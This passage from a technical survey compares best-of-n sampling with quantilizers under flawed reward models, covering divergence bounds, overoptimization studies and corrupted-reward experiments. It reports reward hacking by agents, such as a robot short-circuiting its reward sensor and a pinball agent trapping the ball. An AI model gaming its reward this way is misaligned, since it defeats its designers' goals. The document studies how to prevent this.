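The χ²-divergence lies between KL divergence and the largest density ratio. It is defined here without the factor of one half that Huang and colleagues use. For best-of-n, Mroueh gives it as (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is 49.25 at n = 100. For a quantilizer, it is 1/q − 1.

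The next table sets each of the three budgets at the level that best-of-100 uses and gives the average rank that each method achieves.

| Budget | Best possible average rank | Shape of the best rule's density ratio | Best-of-100 | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio of 100 | 0.99500 | Flat above a cutoff | 0.99010 | 0.99500 |
| χ²-divergence of 49.25 | 0.99116 | Rises in a straight line above a cutoff | 0.99010 | 0.99005 |
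| KL divergence of 3.615 nats | 0.99010 | Rises exponentially with rank | 0.99010 | 0.98654 |

The quantilizer is the best rule under a cap on the density ratio, and best-of-n is almost the best under a limit on KL divergence. Under a limit on χ²-divergence, the two perform almost equally well, and both do slightly worse than a rule of the kind that Huang and colleagues use.

A limit on the χ² divergence from the base model bounds expected cost, but only if the cost has a finite standard deviation under the base model. Expected cost then rises by at most that standard deviation times the square root of the divergence. Suppose a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance under the base model and a cost of a million. The standard deviation is about 1,000, so the χ² divergence of best-of-100 limits expected cost to about 7,000, whereas the cap on its density ratio limits it to 100.

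Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for using χ² rather than KL divergence when training by reinforcement learning. They assume that the score and the true reward are correlated under the base policy, and prove that maximizing the score minus a suitable χ² penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. They tested this on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and on a language model trained with human feedback. The χ² penalty was less sensitive to its settings than a KL penalty and often led to a higher true reward. But the bound concerns average performance, and a score can correlate well with true reward while failing to reflect a one-in-a-million disaster.

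The right measure of distance therefore depends on what one knows about the harm. KL divergence is reasonable if the aim is to keep a model's general abilities and style, and no single output could do much damage. If the cost has no known limit, only a cap on the density ratio gives a guarantee that requires knowing just the base model's average cost. That makes the quantilizer the better method in principle, though its average rank is only slightly better than that of best-of-n with the same cap.

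## Where in the ranking the score goes wrong

A cap on the density ratio limits how much harm selection can add, but it doesn't guarantee better outputs. If the score is inaccurate for the outputs it ranks highest, a selection rule can stay within the cap and still return worse outputs than the base model. Whether that happens depends on how good the outputs are at each rank.

### The rank curve

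The *rank curve* Q(u) is the average true value of the outputs at rank u, where true value is what the designer actually wants. For a mathematics problem with right and wrong answers, Q(0.9) is the share of correct answers among outputs that outscore exactly 90% of the base distribution. The curve never falls if the score is perfect, and it is flat if the score is useless.

The average true value that a selection rule achieves is a weighted average of this curve, and the weights are the rule's density ratios. A q-quantilizer averages the curve evenly over the top q. Best-of-n gives rank u the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹, so its average true value is

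∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, taken from 0 to 1.

Gui, Shao and colleagues build *Whether or Where?* on this identity, which they call standard and trace to Khalaf and colleagues. With it, one stored pool of responses with known true values is enough to calculate best-of-n's performance at every n up to the pool's size.

### A score that fails in the top 1%

Suppose that an output's true value equals its rank up to rank 0.99 and is zero above that. The score is then exactly right for 99% of outputs. The average true value is n/(n + 1) · 0.99ⁿ⁺¹ for best-of-n and 1 − q/2 − 0.00995/q for a quantilizer with q of at least 0.01.

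| n | Best-of-n | Quantilizer with q = 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0 |

Best-of-n peaks at 0.814, with n = 9 and n = 10 exactly tied. The quantilizer peaks at 0.859 when q is about 0.141. At these peaks, the quantilizer also has the lower bound on expected cost, about 7 times the base's expected cost, compared with 9 or 10 times for best-of-n.

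But a designer who sets q to 1/n can do worse than best-of-n. The quantilizer does better for n up to 21 and worse for larger n. With q = 0.01, it samples only from the worthless top 1%, whereas best-of-100 has a 37% chance of drawing no samples from that 1%.

The 0.01-quantilizer's result is consistent with Taylor's theorem. If the score is an output's rank and the cost is the value lost when an output is worthless, the average cost under the base is 0.00995, and the theorem's upper bound on the quantilizer's expected cost is 0.995. The quantilizer reaches that bound, and its expected score is also 0.995, so its expected true value is zero. Sampling from the base without selection would give 0.49.

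The theorem can still help a designer choose q. Subtracting the ceiling on cost from the expected score gives a guaranteed true value of 1 − q/2 − 0.00995/q, which is largest at q ≈ 0.141. So a designer who knew only the base's average cost would pick the best q without knowing where in the ranking the score fails. The same calculation for best-of-n gives n = 9.

A well-tuned quantilizer matches or beats best-of-n on any rank curve. Given the runner-up's rank, best-of-n is a quantilizer with its cutoff at that rank. Its average true value is therefore a weighted average of the values that quantilizers with various cutoffs achieve, which can't exceed the highest of those values. Finding the right q is difficult because it depends on the curve.

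### When another draw stops helping

A new draw changes the result only if it outscores the best one so far. The answer's value then changes by however much the curve rises or falls between the two ranks. After n draws, the chance that the current best lies below rank u and the next draw lands above u is uⁿ(1 − u), which is largest at u = n/(n + 1). The effect of the tenth draw therefore depends most on the curve around rank 0.9, and that of the hundredth on the curve around 0.99. In the worked example, the tenth draw adds nothing on average, because the gain from moving up the slope exactly equals the loss from sometimes landing in the worthless 1%.

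Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that best-of-n's average performance, plotted against n, never has more turning points than the rank curve. If the rank curve only rises, extra draws never lower average performance. If the rank curve rises to a single peak and then falls, so does best-of-n's average performance, and a developer can safely stop at the first n where another draw doesn't improve it.

Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that performance has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but this can't be right in general. Suppose the curve is 0 up to rank 0.5, 1 from there to 0.99, 0 from there to 0.9999, and 1 above that. Best-of-n's average true value rises to 0.93 at n = 6, falls to 0.06 at n = 500, and is almost 1 at n = 100,000. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if the curve itself turns at most once.

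They call the point past which the true reward declines the *hacking threshold*, and their method for finding it is HedgeTune. It takes a sample of outputs with both scores and true rewards, estimates the rank curve, and solves for the n at which the slope of performance is zero. In the worked example the solution is 9.49, midway between the two tied values. The true rewards might come from a stronger reward model that takes too much compute to run on every candidate. If the curve has several turns, the slope is zero at more than one n, and one of those can be a minimum.

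### Average scores and extreme scores

When answers are either correct or wrong, performance depends on different features of the score at small n and at large n. With two draws, selection matters only if one answer is correct and the other wrong. Best-of-2 therefore beats a single draw exactly when a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. With thousands of draws, the result depends on whether the very highest scores go to correct or wrong answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* uses these two conditions to distinguish four phases.

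| Does a correct answer usually outscore a wrong one? | Which answers get the very highest scores? | Typical accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | Rises towards 100% |
| No | Correct | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Yes | Wrong | Rises, then falls towards 0 |
| No | Wrong | Falls towards 0 |

The third row is the usual form of overoptimization. If the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, it occurs when correct answers have the higher average but wrong answers have the wider spread. The best wrong answer's score catches up with the best correct answer's at roughly

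n = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

This is a rough crossover point, not the exact best n, and it is very sensitive to the spreads. Suppose correct answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average 1 point higher than wrong answers' scores. The crossover is at about 3,000 draws if the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, but at about 260 if it is 1.3. In both cases a correct answer outscores a wrong one about 73% of the time, so a test on ordinary pairs would hardly distinguish the two reward models.

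The paper checks this on 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming, with 10,000 responses for each. Six reward models scored the responses. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but in most settings the scores of wrong answers varied more, a pattern that leads to overoptimization.

Its proposed remedy doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The procedure fits two bell curves to the scores drawn so far, treats the curve with the higher average as the scores of correct answers, and stops once the number of draws passes the estimated crossover, but never before 32 draws. With the reward model that overoptimized most often, this improved accuracy on problems where best-of-n's accuracy declined, and it used fewer draws. The procedure depends on correct answers scoring higher on average, so it can't help with problems in the table's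 last row.

### How often best-of-n gets worse in practice

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimization in 2022. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of true value. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those pairs. They then used best-of-n with a small model to choose answers, and scored those answers with the gold model.

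As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of best-of-n's KL divergence from the base, computed from the usual formula. The gold score, measured relative to the base's average, followed

gold score = d · (α − β·d),

where α and β depend on the small reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

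The formula implies a slow decline. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base's level at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak is at n = 100, best-of-n doesn't become as bad as the base until about n = 5 million. In the worked example, the peak is at n = 10, and best-of-n is already worse than the base at n = 69. The slower decline under the formula suggests that the errors of these trained reward models were spread through the ranking, with no sudden drop in gold score near the top.

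Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. The size of the model that wrote the answers had little effect on when the gold score began to decline, since answers from models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Khalaf and colleagues used a similar design with reward models of 44 million parameters. They trained these on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs, and used them to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell. In others the small model's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, and it was best not to select at all.

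Soft Best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one at random, with a setting that controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. In a simulation with 60,000 responses to one prompt, the true reward was set to fall as the score rose within the top 5% and to equal the score everywhere else. From about 50 draws onwards, Soft Best-of-n at its best setting gave an expected true reward about 10% higher than best-of-n.

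Much stronger selection can still help if the reward model is good. Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses to each prompt and compared best-of-8,192 with InferenceTimePessimism, their more cautious rule. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MATH, a harder set. The next table gives the change in accuracy for the open model Mistral-7B, as a percentage of the base model's accuracy.

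| Reward model, smallest first | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, cautious rule | MATH, best-of-8,192 | MATH, cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| Gemma-RM | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
| Llama-RM | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| ArmoRM | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

With OASST, selecting from 8,192 answers was worse than taking the first one. With the two largest reward models, selecting from 8,192 greatly increased accuracy, and with ArmoRM on GSM8K the cautious rule's gain was clearly smaller. The comparison also favours the cautious rule, because Huang and colleagues chose its best setting but kept n fixed at 8,192. Many of the smaller differences are within the margin of error, and Huang and colleagues report that the two methods perform similarly when n is well chosen.

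Gui, Shao and colleagues looked for declines directly in the rank curve. Their main measure is the average true value in the top slice of the ranking minus the average over all outputs. If the difference is negative, picking at random from the slice gives a lower true value on average than sampling from the base.

They first scored 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500, a subset of MATH, with four reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, accuracy never declined by a statistically clear amount. The one clear decline came when a reward model called Tulu scored the MATH-500 answers without the questions. Its best n dropped from 64 to 4, and accuracy at n = 256 was 6 percentage points below its peak. The measure for the top 1% fell from +0.054 to −0.031.

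The missing question may not be the cause, though. Masking the question while keeping the original chat format produced no clear decline, so the changed format may have disrupted the reward model's scoring.

They then used a public collection with 32 answers per prompt and tested 13 reward models on five tasks. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of the ranking was no worse than average. All six exceptions were on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 6 percentage points by n = 32. With three other reward models, accuracy fell from the second draw and was down 8 to 17 points by n = 32. One of these, Nemotron, has 340 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent the problem.

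For each combination, they used half the data to decide whether to limit n and the other half to check the result. In the six bad cases, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points over best-of-32. Over all 65 combinations, the gain was less than 1 point, because most needed no limit.

The top-slice measure, which covers only the top of the ranking, predicted where a limit would help only slightly better than ordinary ranking accuracy did. Given one case where a limit helped and one where it didn't, the top-slice measure put them in the right order 98% of the time and ordinary ranking accuracy did so 97% of the time, a difference that was not statistically clear. In this collection, the reward models that failed at the top were mostly inaccurate overall too.

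These results cover only values of n up to the number of answers collected per prompt. With 32 answers per prompt, for example, we can't tell what would happen at n = 8,192.

### Changing the ranking

A quantilizer or a limit on n leaves the rank curve unchanged and gives less weight to the top of the ranking. Another approach is to improve the curve by lowering the scores least likely to be reliable.

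Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of unusual responses. They train a small network on ordinary responses from the base model to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts well on familiar kinds of response and badly on unfamiliar ones, so they use its prediction error to estimate how unusual a response is. They subtract a multiple of this error from each response's score and return the response with the highest adjusted score.

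They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B and OASST, the small reward model that did badly in Huang and colleagues' experiments. They trained the network only on responses to GSM8K problems, so the other two benchmarks test whether it works on unfamiliar tasks. Each cell gives the peak accuracy over all n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
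|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. The table still shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak, although the text describes the improvement with n as monotonic. On the two unfamiliar benchmarks, the best method ignored the reward model and returned the most typical response. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks, using the reward model's score at n = 512 reduced accuracy to almost zero.

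Yu and colleagues describe a long, wrong answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 and the adjusted score ranked 996th. They think the answer looked unusual because it ignored the requested format, so part of the adjustment's benefit may come from favouring well-formatted answers. A penalty on unusual responses could also reject a correct solution that takes an unfamiliar approach.

The expected cost is still at most n times the base's, because this bound holds for any way of ranking the candidates. The penalty can therefore improve the average answer without weakening the bound, but it may not remove a harmful answer that looks ordinary.

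### Errors with heavy tails

The worked example simply assumes that the score fails at the top. Kwa and colleagues show how a similar failure arises from random errors if very large errors are common enough. Suppose the score is the true value plus an independent error, and consider only outputs that score above some threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of those outputs returns to the base's average as the threshold rises. (The theorem needs a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails. When the sum of two independent errors is huge, it must nearly always be because one of them is huge.)

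For example, suppose half of all outputs have a true value of 0 and half have a true value of 5, so the base's average is 2.5. The next table gives the average true value of outputs scoring above each threshold, for three kinds of error. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 5, and the exponential errors have an average of 5. In the last column, an error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x ≥ 1.

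| Score above | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.37 | 3.66 | 4.00 |
| 20 | 4.89 | 3.66 | 3.20 |
| 50 | 5.00 | 3.66 | 2.76 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 3.66 | 2.63 |

To score above 100, a worthless output needs an error above 100, while a good one needs an error above 95. If the errors are normal, an error above 95 is about 300 million times as likely as one above 100, so almost every output that scores above 100 is good. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an error above 95 is only 11% more likely than one above 100, so a score above 100 is hardly any evidence of the output's true value.

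A strict quantilizer has the same problem, because a quantilizer samples at random from everything above a threshold. In the last column, the thresholds of 10 and 100 correspond to q = 0.025 and q ≈ 0.0001. The stricter quantilizer's average true value is 2.63, compared with 4.00 for the looser one and only slightly better than no selection. Its bound on expected cost is over 200 times as high. Choosing at random within the slice doesn't help, because most outputs that high in the ranking got there through a large error.

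Gui, Shao and colleagues prove a matching result for best-of-n when the true value is bounded. As the rank approaches 1, the rank curve approaches the best possible value if the errors are normal, levels off below it if they are exponential, and returns to the base's average if they are heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, some finite n is best if at least some amount of selection beats the base.

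The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concludes that "you shouldn't optimize too hard" if the errors are heavy-tailed, but can otherwise go "full speed ahead".

The second half of that advice depends on the errors being independent of the true value. Gui, Shao and colleagues show that even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than random selection if the worst outputs have the most variable scores. With enough draws, one of these bad outputs will nearly always have the highest score.

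Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models give heavy-tailed scores. They had two open reward models score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, also score 16,000 responses written by the chat model Llama. The scores were roughly normal in most tests, although Starling's scores for the random tokens were harder to classify. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it. Kwa and colleagues also think the errors probably depend on the true value in practice.

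The declines that Gao and colleagues measured also count against the simplest light-tailed model, in which true value and error are independent and both normal. Under that model, the average true value would rise in a straight line with the score. Since it eventually fell, their reward models' errors must have had some other distribution or depended on the true value.

Testing at moderate n can miss a heavy tail. Gui, Shao and colleagues ran simulations with up to 512 draws, using errors from Student's t-distribution, which looks like a normal distribution but has heavier tails. With the heaviest tails they tried, performance rose and then fell at every level of correlation between score and true value. With the lightest (30 degrees of freedom), performance was still rising at 512 draws, although by their theorem it must eventually fall back to the base's average.

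## Whether the unmeasured part of the goal is only a cost

The bounds on expected cost assume that whatever the score leaves out can only do harm, but scores leave out benefits too. For example, if a reward model gives no credit for warning about a dangerous drug interaction, selecting for a high score can make such warnings rarer.

Carey works out what happens to the quantilizer's guarantee when unmeasured effects can be good as well as bad. An action's true performance is the explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, plus an *implicit reward*, which is unknown. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, which are *k-adequate* if their average implicit reward is at least −k. This condition reflects the idea that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions but must then show them in the demonstrations. Carey judges each strategy by its expected performance under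 the worst implicit reward for which the demonstrations are k-adequate.

### Three kinds of limit

Suppose first that the implicit reward can't exceed some limit b. If b is zero, the cost is just the implicit reward with its sign reversed, and Taylor's theorems apply. Carey extends them to positive b. Define an action's shortfall as b minus its implicit reward. The shortfall is never negative and averages at most b + k under the base, so a q-quantilizer raises it to at most (b + k)/q. The quantilizer's expected implicit reward is therefore at least

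b − (b + k)/q.

The same step works for best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q. Quantilizing still gives the best guarantee of any strategy, but allowing for even small benefits weakens that guarantee a lot. At n = 100 or q = 0.01, each unit increase in b, the largest possible implicit reward, lowers the guarantee by 99, because common benefits can offset a rare disaster in the average. If 99% of actions have an implicit reward of 1, the other 1% can have −99 and the average is still zero.

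Now suppose that the implicit reward has no upper limit but can't fall below −L. Taking the top-scoring action guarantees its score minus L, and imitating the demonstrators guarantees their average score minus k. A quantilizer does no better than the better of these two. It never takes an action below its cutoff, so an adversary can put all the benefits there and give every action above the cutoff the worst value, −L. A designer who has to accept −L anyway might as well take the top score. Best-of-n almost never returns the lowest-ranked actions, so it has practically the same problem. (Carey's formal statement says that no strategy can beat *either* guarantee, which is too strong, but the proof does show that none can beat the better one.)

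If the unmeasured part of the goal can add unlimited harm or benefit, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee. Any other strategy makes some action more likely than it is under the base distribution and another less likely. The adversary can then assign a huge harm to the first action and enough benefit to the second to keep the base distribution's average unchanged.

The next table applies these results to the ten investment plans, assuming the designer knows that the implicit reward averages at least −0.3 under the base. Each cell gives the guaranteed sum of expected score and implicit reward, in thousands of dollars. The maximizer can choose only from the ten plans.

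| Limit on the implicit reward | Imitation | 0.1-quantilizer | Best-of-10 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 6.3 | −10 |
| At most 1 | 4.6 | −2.4 | −2.2 | −109 |
| At least −10 | 4.6 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 10 |
| At least −30 | 4.6 | −20.4 | −20.8 | −10 |
| None | 4.6 | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

In the second row, a looser quantilizer would beat imitation. If the plans cannot have hidden benefits, the best q is 0.15, which guarantees 7.1. If they can have hidden benefits of up to 1, the best q is 0.55 and the guarantee drops to 5.4.

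### Two plans that break the proof

The proof of the best-of-n bound, which adds up the candidates' costs, fails in the same way. Suppose an investor has bought a factory, and human investors close such factories half the time. Closing it makes more profit but has an implicit reward of −1,000, because the town loses its main employer. Keeping it open has an implicit reward of +1,000. The average implicit reward under the base distribution is zero, so the bound would put best-of-n's expected cost at n times zero.

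Best-of-2 closes the factory 75% of the time, for an expected cost of 500. With ten draws the expected cost is 998. If the two implicit rewards were a million instead of a thousand, these expected costs would be a thousand times larger, but the base's average would still be zero. The proof fails because its first step, that the winner's cost is at most the sum of the candidates' costs, is false here. If the batch contains one plan of each kind, the winner costs 1,000 and the other candidate costs −1,000, so the sum is zero.

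What goes wrong is that the designer knows only the net average. Someone who records harms and benefits separately can still use the bound. In this example the base's harm, counted alone, averages 500, and best-of-2's averages 750, which is within the limit of twice 500. Selection can also take away benefits, but it can't take away more than the base had. So, compared with a single draw from the base, best-of-n's expected implicit reward falls by at most

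the base's average benefit + (n − 1) × the base's average harm.

If a developer samples a model's answers and counts the harmful ones, the bound applies to that count, whatever benefits the score ignores. But the usual argument for imitating people is that they do more good than harm, and that doesn't establish how much harm they do on average. Surgeons, for example, injure some patients and save many more. If the score measures something like patients' same-day satisfaction, selection could keep the injuries and lose much of the benefit that outweighed them.

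### Corrupted rewards

Another way to avoid the problem is to limit how many outputs can have a wrong score. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. True and observed rewards both lie between 0 and 1, and at most a fraction f of the robot's possible states show a wrong reward. Some such limit is necessary because, if any state's reward could be wrong in any way, every agent's worst-case loss would be at least half the largest possible loss.

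Their quantilising agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least t, goes there and stays. Everitt and colleagues assume that good states are common, in the sense that at most a fraction t of states have a true reward below t, for every t. At least 1 − t of the states then pass the threshold, so the agent picks a corrupted one with probability at most f/(1 − t). Its average true reward is at least

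t · (1 − f/(1 − t)),

which is highest at t = 1 − √f. If one state in a thousand is corrupted, the agent gets at least 0.94 out of 1, and if one in a hundred is, at least 0.81. An agent that goes to the highest observed reward may get nothing in either case.

This is close to Taylor's theorem with a base uniform over states. Each corrupted state can do at most 1 unit of harm, so the base's average harm is at most f, and hidden benefits elsewhere can't offset the harm in that average.

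It matters whether the agent randomizes over states or over actions. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to an honest state and all the others lead to a corrupted state with a slightly higher observed reward. Common methods that randomize actions end up in the corrupted state nearly all the time, while the quantilizing agent picks each state half the time. A quantilizer whose base distribution was uniform over actions would do no better than those methods.

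Everitt and colleagues tested the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupted tile shows a reward of 1, but its true reward is 0. One to four goal tiles have a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles have a true reward of 0.1. The baselines are Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and a softmax version that chooses actions more randomly. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps.

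| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilising, t = 0.2 | Quantilising, t = 0.5 | Quantilising, t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

At all three thresholds, only the goals and the corrupted tile qualify, so an even choice among them should earn an average of 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals roughly fit. Those for one goal are well below 0.45, which suggests that the agent wasn't choosing evenly there. Results also varied widely between runs, because the agent makes one choice and keeps to it for the whole run. With four goals, it should spend about one run in five on the corrupted tile.

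The experiment has no best-of-n agent, but we can calculate how one would do on the grid with four goals. Suppose it draws n tiles at random and stays on the one with the highest observed reward. Its average true reward peaks at 0.52 when n is 9 and falls to about 0.02 when n is 100. Even with the best n, it does clearly worse than the random pick, which gets 0.72.

### Where to put the cutoff, and where to stop the score

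The quantilising agent's threshold is a level of reward, whereas a q-quantilizer's cutoff is a fraction of the base distribution. A threshold on the score is safe only if many good options pass it. Among the ten investment plans, a rule that picks at random from the plans within 10% of the top score always returns the false rumour, because the rumour scores 20 and the next-best plan scores 9.

Sampling from a fixed top share of outputs can also fail. Quantilizing works well if most outputs in the top fraction q have low cost and the few high-cost ones have the very highest scores. If q is too large, the top fraction fills up with mediocre outputs, and if q is too small, only the high-cost ones are left. If every high-scoring output has a high cost, no choice of q helps, and the designer needs a different score.

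Sometimes the designer can change the chart by capping the score. For example, a designer who wants a machine to make one paperclip can cap the score at one paperclip and provide enough steel and tools that there are many ordinary ways to make it. The top of the ranking then contains many harmless plans as well as any strange ones.

A cap on the score also limits how much best-of-n can favour any one output. Suppose the designer counts any profit above 8 as 8. The rumour, the merger and the growth firms now tie for the top score, and together they make up 15% of the base. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, it returns the rumour at most one time in fifteen, however large n is. Without the cap, best-of-100 returns it 63% of the time. In general, if a share s of the base reaches the cap, no output becomes more than 1/s times as likely as it is in the base, so best-of-n behaves like a quantilizer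 with q = s once n is large. The drawback is that best-of-n no longer favours an excellent plan over a good one if both reach the cap.

### Three games

Carey also tested quantilizers on altered versions of three standard reinforcement-learning tasks. In each, the agent receives a reward that only partly matches the true goal.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Explicit reward | True goal | What the optimizer did |
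|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball |

The optimizers were reinforcement-learning agents trained on the explicit reward, using a different algorithm for each task (SARSA, PPO and Rainbow). The imitator was a neural network trained to copy all the demonstrations. Each quantilizer was a similar network trained to copy only the fraction q of demonstrations with the highest explicit reward. The paper's text gives q as 0.125 to 0.5, but its plotted results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each.

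The quantilizers beat the optimizers on true performance in all three tasks. They clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper at q = 0.01. Quantilizers with larger q hardly improved on the imitator there, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than it did. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong.

Of the three environments, only Video Pinball has an implicit reward that can never be positive, so it was the only one where the quantilizers had a guarantee. In Hopper and Mountain Car, only the imitator had one. Quantilizers probably did well in Hopper because the human runs with more forward lean also tended to be better runs, so copying the top 1% meant copying better players. In Video Pinball, lowering q didn't clearly raise the explicit reward, so the experiment is a weak test of what happens when a quantilizer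 optimises a flawed score more strongly.

The networks also had very little data from which to learn pinball, since one per cent of 380 games is about four. A network trained on a few demonstrations can also do things that none of the players did, and the guarantee doesn't cover those actions. Carey acknowledges that the trained agents only approximate a quantilizer and so may not match the theory. Among current methods, this is closer to fine-tuning a model on its highest-scoring answers than to choosing one answer when a user asks a question.

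### What is missing for language models

The experiments by Carey and by Everitt and colleagues show that an optimizer can do very badly on a flawed reward while a quantilizer does reasonably well. But those optimizers could learn behaviour that the base would almost never produce. Best-of-n can't, so the optimizers' failures are weak evidence of how it would compare with a quantilizer. The base in these tasks was also either human players or a small grid, so the experiments didn't address what else a large language model might have learned.

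No experiment directly comparing best-of-n with a quantilizer on a language model seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Sriraman and Block come closest in theory, since their variant of best-of-n is a finite-sample quantilizer, but they ran no experiments and suggest that the variant may be too conservative in practice. Khalaf and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Gui, Shao and colleagues all ran experiments, but they tested other alternatives to ordinary best-of-n.

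The missing comparison would take little work, because anyone with a stored pool of scored and graded answers can calculate the result of a random pick from the top k without generating new answers. But most such pools contain only right-or-wrong grades, so they can't show what happens when the score doesn't measure a large benefit or a rare disaster. Testing that would require tasks where graders record harms and benefits separately, and where some harms and some benefits are much larger than the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

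## One selection or many

The bound of n times the base's expected cost applies to a single choice among n finished outputs. Most systems that use best-of-n choose many times, and that factor can stay at n or rise far above it, depending on how the choices combine.

### Many separate tasks

Suppose a firm runs best-of-n on T separate tasks, and the harm from each task depends only on the answer chosen for it. Write c for the base's expected cost on one task. Each choice has an expected cost of at most n × c, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

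expected total cost ≤ n × T × c.

The base alone would cost T × c on the same tasks, so selection still multiplies the expected cost by at most n. The tasks don't have to be statistically independent, but a choice on one task must not make later tasks riskier, as it might if earlier winners go into later prompts.

The total can still become large. If the base gives a harmful answer once in a million tasks, best-of-100 gives one at most once in 10,000. Over 10,000 independent tasks, the chance of at least one harmful answer could be as high as 63%, compared with 1% without selection. To keep that chance below one in a thousand, the firm would need a base that gives a harmful answer less than once in a billion tasks. Confirming such a rate by sampling would take about 3 billion answers with no harmful ones among them.

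A q-quantilizer has the same bound with 1/q in place of n, so its comparison with best-of-n is the same as for a single choice.

The sum is the wrong calculation if harm comes from a combination of answers. Ten trades might each be harmless but crash a market together. Selection can make each trade up to n times as likely, so it can make the combination up to n¹⁰ times as likely.

### Selecting at every step

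In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) apply best-of-n while a response is being written. The model writes n continuations of a fixed length, and a second model predicts the score of a full response that begins with each one. The system keeps the best continuation and repeats from there. This *blockwise best-of-n* reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-n with up to ten times fewer candidates. Users also see the first words sooner, because the system doesn't have to finish n whole responses before it shows anything.

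Selecting at every step allows a much higher density ratio, though. Each selection makes a continuation at most n times as likely as it was under the base, given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its steps' probabilities, so over T steps the density ratio can reach nᵀ. With four candidates at each of ten steps, that is 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. Choosing among four complete responses requires generating about as much text, but the ratio is at most 4.

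Adding up costs gives the same answer. If the model wrote four openings, then four continuations of each, and so on for ten steps, the tree would contain 4¹⁰ complete responses, and each one, taken alone, would follow the base distribution. Stepwise selection returns one of them, so that response's cost is at most the sum of all their costs. The system never writes most of the tree, but Beirami and colleagues point out that it effectively scores exponentially many complete responses.

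How close a real harm comes to the ceiling depends on how likely each step is. In the next table, a harmful plan takes ten steps, the scorer always gives the highest score to the step that continues it, and the complete plan outscores every other.

| Chance that the base takes each step | Base completes the plan | Best-of-4 on complete plans | Best-of-4 at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 52% |
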